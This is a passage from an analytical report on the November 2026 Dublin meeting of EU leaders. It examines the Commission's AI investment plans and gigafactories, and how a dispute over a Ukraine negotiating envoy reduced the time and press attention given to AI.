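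The EU could not pay such a sum from its own budget under any likely agreement. In July 2025 the Commission had proposed about €409 billion over seven years for the Competitiveness Fund, to cover research, defence, clean technology and much else. Von der Leyen therefore expected private investors to contribute, and later said they would provide most of the money. The €30 billion for gigafactories would cover 6% of her estimate, and the EU's own €10 billion only 2%.

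She may have chosen the figure partly to influence the budget negotiations, since a Commission president who wants more money for technology has reason to show governments how large the gap is. The estimate could still be accurate, but governments would need to see how the Commission calculated it before relying on it for more than an order of magnitude.

The plans for industry were also not entirely new. The Commission had adopted a strategy called Apply AI in October 2025, with measures for about ten industries, and was due to hold a summit on it in Brussels on 17 November. In Dublin, von der Leyen spoke of "visions" and concrete steps for the five industries where AI could create the most value. Concentrating on five could well be an improvement, because a plan for ten or more tends to give little to each. She said the leaders supported this work, which is probably the closest they came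 to giving the Commission an instruction on AI.

### What followed by early December

On 30 November, about when von der Leyen had promised the first industry plan, Jim Hagemann Snabe published something close to it, a "blueprint" with recommendations to her. Snabe, a former head of the German software company SAP, was the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI. The blueprint's title includes the words "Part A", so more is presumably coming.

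The timing and subject fit, but it is not clear that this was the plan she had in mind in Dublin. Snabe was advising the Commission, which did not have to accept the recommendations. Companies in the five industries would still have to wait for the Commission to say which recommendations it accepted and how it would pay for them.

Snabe said speeding up Europe's role in AI was "urgent", and that the winner would be the society "best at putting AI to work in a responsible way", not the region with the most powerful AI. That is close to von der Leyen's position in September. When she received the blueprint, she sounded closer to Mensch and Macron, warning that if Europe had to rely on foreign AI, "our progress will be at the mercy of others". By then China was proposing export controls of its own, so she could no longer assume Europe would have another foreign supplier if Washington cut off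 access again.

Snabe thought Europe had only 12 to 18 months to catch up with the US and China, according to the headline of Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). If he was right, the EU's main source of public money will arrive late. Counted from the end of November 2026, his deadline falls between late November 2027 and the end of May 2028, and the next EU budget begins only in January 2028. A large computing centre then takes time to build. Companies could start using existing AI much sooner, which may be why he emphasised that so much.

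NewsIreland.EU also reports an EU target of tripling Europe's share of the world's AI computing power to 15% by 2030, which implies a share of about 5% now. That is much harder than tripling Europe's capacity, because the United States and China are building too. If the world's capacity doubled every year for four years, it would grow 16-fold, and Europe's would have to grow 48-fold to reach 15%. Seven gigafactories could contribute to that, but they would have to move from planning to construction soon.

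The financing proposal was more important than the blueprint because it was supposed to explain where the €500 billion would come from. Von der Leyen had promised it for the leaders' next meeting, the Brussels summit of 26 and 27 November. The European Council's (2026) published agenda for that summit consisted of the long-term budget, money for Ukraine and the leadership of the European Central Bank. Costa's invitation letter of 24 November, *Special European Council of 26-27 November 2026* (Costa, 2026), likewise emphasised the budget and Ukraine's needs for 2027.

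AI was not a separate subject in Brussels, but the leaders could still affect it through the budget. A larger Competitiveness Fund would help the gigafactories more than a statement of support. When von der Leyen spoke about the €500 billion again on 30 November, three days after the summit, NewsIreland.EU still described it as an estimate and gave no breakdown of the cost between the EU, national governments and companies. Investors would need that breakdown to judge how much risk the EU and governments were willing to take.

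Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the Tech Creators meeting in Paris for 2 December to strengthen cooperation between European technology leaders and reduce Europe's dependence on others. The two governments could organise it without waiting for the other EU members, and they can promise contracts of their own, but they cannot commit the EU budget or change EU procurement rules.

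The leaders are due to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen, the Belgian castle where they held their retreat on competitiveness a year earlier. Xinhua links that discussion to the governance of AI, while Anadolu and EconoTimes describe it as a discussion of AI in general. A general discussion would again have to divide its time between safety, which is Hinton's subject, and how to pay for computing power.

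## How far did the row push AI aside?

Politico reported that the leaders spent most of Friday on Ukraine, so the row took a good deal of time away from AI. It also drew much of the general political press's attention away from AI, though it had less effect on business and technology coverage. But it is hard to find a decision on AI that the leaders would have made if the row had not happened.

### A headline from before the meeting

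At 07:00 Brussels time on 13 November (06:00 in Dublin), Euronews reported that the row had "hijacked" the meeting. Its journalist, Luca Bertuzzi, knew that the leaders were divided but could not yet know how they would spend the day. The headline was in the present tense, but the summary below it used the more cautious phrase "set to dominate".

Less than an hour later, Euronews' German version, *EU-Gipfel in Dublin* (2026), dropped "set to" from the forecast and stated that the dispute *dominiert* (dominates). The Italian headline that morning also described the clash as dominating the summit, and the Portuguese one wrongly turned the dispute into a diplomatic conflict with Ukraine. Someone who read only these headlines could easily have mistaken them for an account of the meeting.

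"Hijacks" also suggests that somebody forced the subject on the others, but António Costa had promised Giorgia Meloni time for it eight days earlier. The report was still a good forecast of how the leaders would spend their time.

### Time in the room

Politico provides the best evidence of how the leaders spent their time, because Barigazzi and von der Burchard finished their report after the meeting and had details from inside it. They wrote that the leaders spent most of Friday on Ukraine, chiefly on who should represent the EU. Over lunch the leaders discussed how to make AI more "sovereign", but they moved on to Ukraine fairly quickly.

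These details come from a Russian translation on InoSMI, a state-owned site that republishes foreign journalism. A translator there might well make a phrase harsher so that the Europeans look disorganised. But it would be hard to mistranslate which subject took most of the day, and two reports from that afternoon support the same conclusion.

The Slovak news agency TASR published a report at 17:42 Brussels time, while the leaders were still meeting, under a headline saying that discussions on Ukraine had overshadowed AI (Teraz.sk, *Diskusie o Ukrajine zatienili na summite EÚ tému umelej inteligencie*, 2026). Six minutes earlier, Bonse had written in taz that the leaders had wanted to concentrate on AI and how the EU could catch up, but that the war was overshadowing an EU meeting yet again. He was reporting from Brussels, so he presumably relied on what people in Dublin told him.

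There does not seem to be a public timetable showing how long each subject took, and the reports give only a rough sequence. AI came up at lunch, the leaders were still discussing Ukraine at about 16:40 Dublin time, and Costa had announced the negotiating team by 17:48. InoSMI's summary of the Politico article says the conversation was about something other than AI from the very beginning, which would mean the leaders also discussed Ukraine in the morning.

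EU leaders often do serious business over meals, so the lunch was less of a demotion than it sounds. According to EconoTimes's account of the European Council's summary, the planned exchanges with Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton both took place. Politico mentions only sovereignty as a lunch topic, so Hinton may have spoken at another time.

If both exchanges did have to fit into lunch, they were short. If lunch lasted two hours and each guest spoke for fifteen minutes, the 27 national leaders, Costa and Ursula von der Leyen would have had about three minutes each to speak about AI, which is enough for a prepared statement but not for much of an argument.

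This was the second time in five months that debate over who should talk to Russia took time from a discussion of Europe's economic position. In June, it delayed the leaders' dinner on China.

### Money and sanctions for Ukraine

The row was not the only Ukraine business in Dublin. The European Council first filed Costa's invitation under "Artificial intelligence" and "Digital infrastructure", and only later added "support for Ukraine" to its description of the meeting.

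"Support for Ukraine" describes money and sanctions, which the leaders also had to discuss, much better than it describes a dispute over who should negotiate. The Council may, however, have preferred not to advertise the dispute. The new description still put AI first, so it is evidence that the agenda had grown, but not of how the leaders would divide their time.

Money was the more pressing of the two. The EU had intended its €90 billion loan, which Hungary held up until April, to cover about two-thirds of Ukraine's needs in 2026 and 2027, so the rest had to come from elsewhere. Politico reported that the leaders discussed how the EU would finance Kyiv in the coming months, and TASR also reported that they were discussing further financial support late that afternoon.

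Sanctions probably took much less time. Von der Leyen told reporters on Thursday, at the start of the European Political Community summit, that the EU was preparing its 22nd package of sanctions against Russia and a proposal on Ukraine's needs for 2027, according to Xinhua. On Friday she promised to present both before the regular summit of 26 and 27 November. The leaders in Dublin therefore had no sanctions proposal to negotiate, and they could not get far on amounts without a financing proposal.

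The row was not to blame for all of the lost time, because the leaders would have talked about Ukraine on 13 November even if Meloni had never written her letter. The Abu Dhabi talks had ended two days before, and the leaders were due to take up a funding gap two weeks later. Xinhua's report from the day lists security guarantees for Ukraine and a review of the Abu Dhabi talks among the expected subjects, alongside Europe's role in the negotiations.

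Politico's "most of Friday" includes some business that would have come up without the row. The row probably took up the largest part, since Politico singles it out, but none of the reports gives the time spent on each subject.

### What the press led with

Press coverage varied more than the word "hijacks" suggests. A preview from the French agency AFP that same morning led with AI rather than Ukraine. The preview, which the South African broadcaster eNCA carried on its business pages as *EU leaders to hold first ever talks on AI in Dublin* (2026), called the meeting "critical talks" that would guide the EU's policy on AI. Stanciuc, writing for the technology site The Next Web, also led with AI.

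After the meeting, Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) covered AI first, in eight paragraphs, then gave five to Ukraine, which it called "another focus". The Irish Times emphasised Ukraine instead. The summary of its *Familiar EU failings aside, Micheál Martin has lived his best life* (2026) describes the leaders as struggling "to speak with one voice", and the newspaper tagged the article with Ukraine and Russia but not AI.

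The table gives the main subject of each report, with times converted to Dublin time, an hour behind Brussels.

| Report | Published | Led with |
|---|---|---|
| Euronews | 06:00, before the meeting | The row over the envoy |
| Stanciuc | 07:41, before or around the start | AI |
| eNCA (AFP) | 08:30, before or around the start | AI |
| Bonse (taz) | 16:36, during the meeting | The negotiating team |
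| Teraz.sk (TASR) | 16:42, during the meeting | Ukraine overshadowing AI |
| Xinhua | 20:51, after the meeting | AI |
| EconoTimes | 23:52, after the meeting | The negotiating team |
| Barigazzi and von der Burchard (Politico) | After the meeting | The negotiating team |
| The Irish Times | The next day | Decisions left open on Ukraine |

Nine reports are a small sample, and the two from the afternoon were filed before the closing press conference, where Costa and von der Leyen made most of their AI announcements. A journalist filing at half past four had an ongoing dispute to report and very little on AI.

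Several news organisations also published separate stories on the envoy dispute and on AI. The Austrian agency APA had one report on the negotiating team and another on von der Leyen's estimate of €500 billion, and EconoTimes did much the same. People who read only business news could have followed the AI discussion without hearing much about Meloni or Kaja Kallas, while those who read the political pages probably saw more about the dispute than about AI.

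In their analysis for Xinhua, Zhao and colleagues called Ukraine the "main political focus" of the two days but wrote that AI "took center stage" on Friday. The two statements are compatible, because Thursday's wider summit was largely about Ukraine. Costa said at the closing press conference that the peace talks had been the summit's main subject, according to Teraz.sk's *Costa* (2026).

"Center stage" is harder to reconcile with Politico's account of Friday. Politico is the better guide to what happened inside the meeting, since its journalists reported how the leaders used their time. Xinhua's ranking follows the official programme and the press conference, where AI featured heavily. Chinese readers may also care more about Europe's place in the AI race than about which European official meets the Russians.

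Even without the row, AI would have had to compete for space in Irish newspapers with the security operation and a protest. Zhao and colleagues report that more than 5,000 police officers took part in the operation, that road closures disrupted the city, and that around 1,000 pro-Palestinian demonstrators marched towards the National Gallery during Thursday's dinner.

### What did AI lose?

The row probably did not prevent a decision on AI, since the informal meeting was never going to adopt AI measures. It can't have caused the gigafactory delays, which were already months old, and even without the row, the leaders would not have settled the budget dispute behind the delays in Dublin.

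None of the main planned subjects dropped out. The Council's summary covers competitiveness, funding, dependence on foreign suppliers, affordable clean energy, safety, security and trust. But the summary is weak evidence of how thoroughly the leaders discussed each subject, because officials can list one whether it got an hour or five minutes.

The row most plausibly made the discussion of AI shallower. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank that Zhao and colleagues cite, found that many of Europe's planned AI facilities lie outside established centres of research and innovation. It also warned that heavy reliance on foreign chip suppliers could create new dependencies. The first problem is one for national leaders because, with seven gigafactories for 27 countries, most governments will not host one, and those that miss out need a reason to help pay. The leaders did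 not have the kind of long private conversation that can sometimes settle such questions.

The leaders also had little time to work out what they meant by sovereignty, on which France and Ireland have different interests. They might have avoided that argument anyway. Costa had planned the day around two outside speakers, and a free afternoon might only have brought more prepared statements.

The case that the row did damage is stronger if one accepts Costa's view that a themed informal meeting gives a subject a political impulse. That impulse depends on leaders, ministers and the public noticing it, so lost attention matters more than at a regular summit, which at least produces written conclusions. According to Politico, the Irish government had presented the day as a rare opportunity for a high-level discussion of AI. The next such discussion is on 5 February 2027, twelve weeks later, though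 Costa may have intended to return to the subject then anyway.

None of these reports quotes a leader, an official or a company complaining that AI got too little time. The Irish Times complained about disunity, and Keating about the treatment of Kallas. This is only weak evidence that nobody minded, because the leaders had chosen to spend the day this way. Emmanuel Macron, who wrote urgently about AI on X, was also defending France's place in the peace talks. Mensch was asking the same governments to move spending to European suppliers, so he had good reason not to criticise the schedule.

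Nobody seems to have defended the priority given to Ukraine at any length, perhaps because nobody objected to it publicly. Costa came closest on Thursday, when he said that others could not decide the future of Europe's security without Europe. Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin expected to meet the following week, and Friedrich Merz's appeal to Washington for no surprises suggests that this was the practical reason for putting Ukraine first. The money for AI, by contrast, depended on a budget that begins in 2028. Given what the leaders knew that morning, their choice was reasonable.

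The Irish Times argued in an editorial on Friday, summarised by Zhao and colleagues, that face-to-face diplomacy is valuable even when nobody expects major decisions. That argument applies to AI as much as to Ukraine. AI policy also has deadlines, though they are less visible than a summit in Shenzhen. Washington issued its June order on Anthropic's models before Europe's leaders had held any dedicated discussion of AI.
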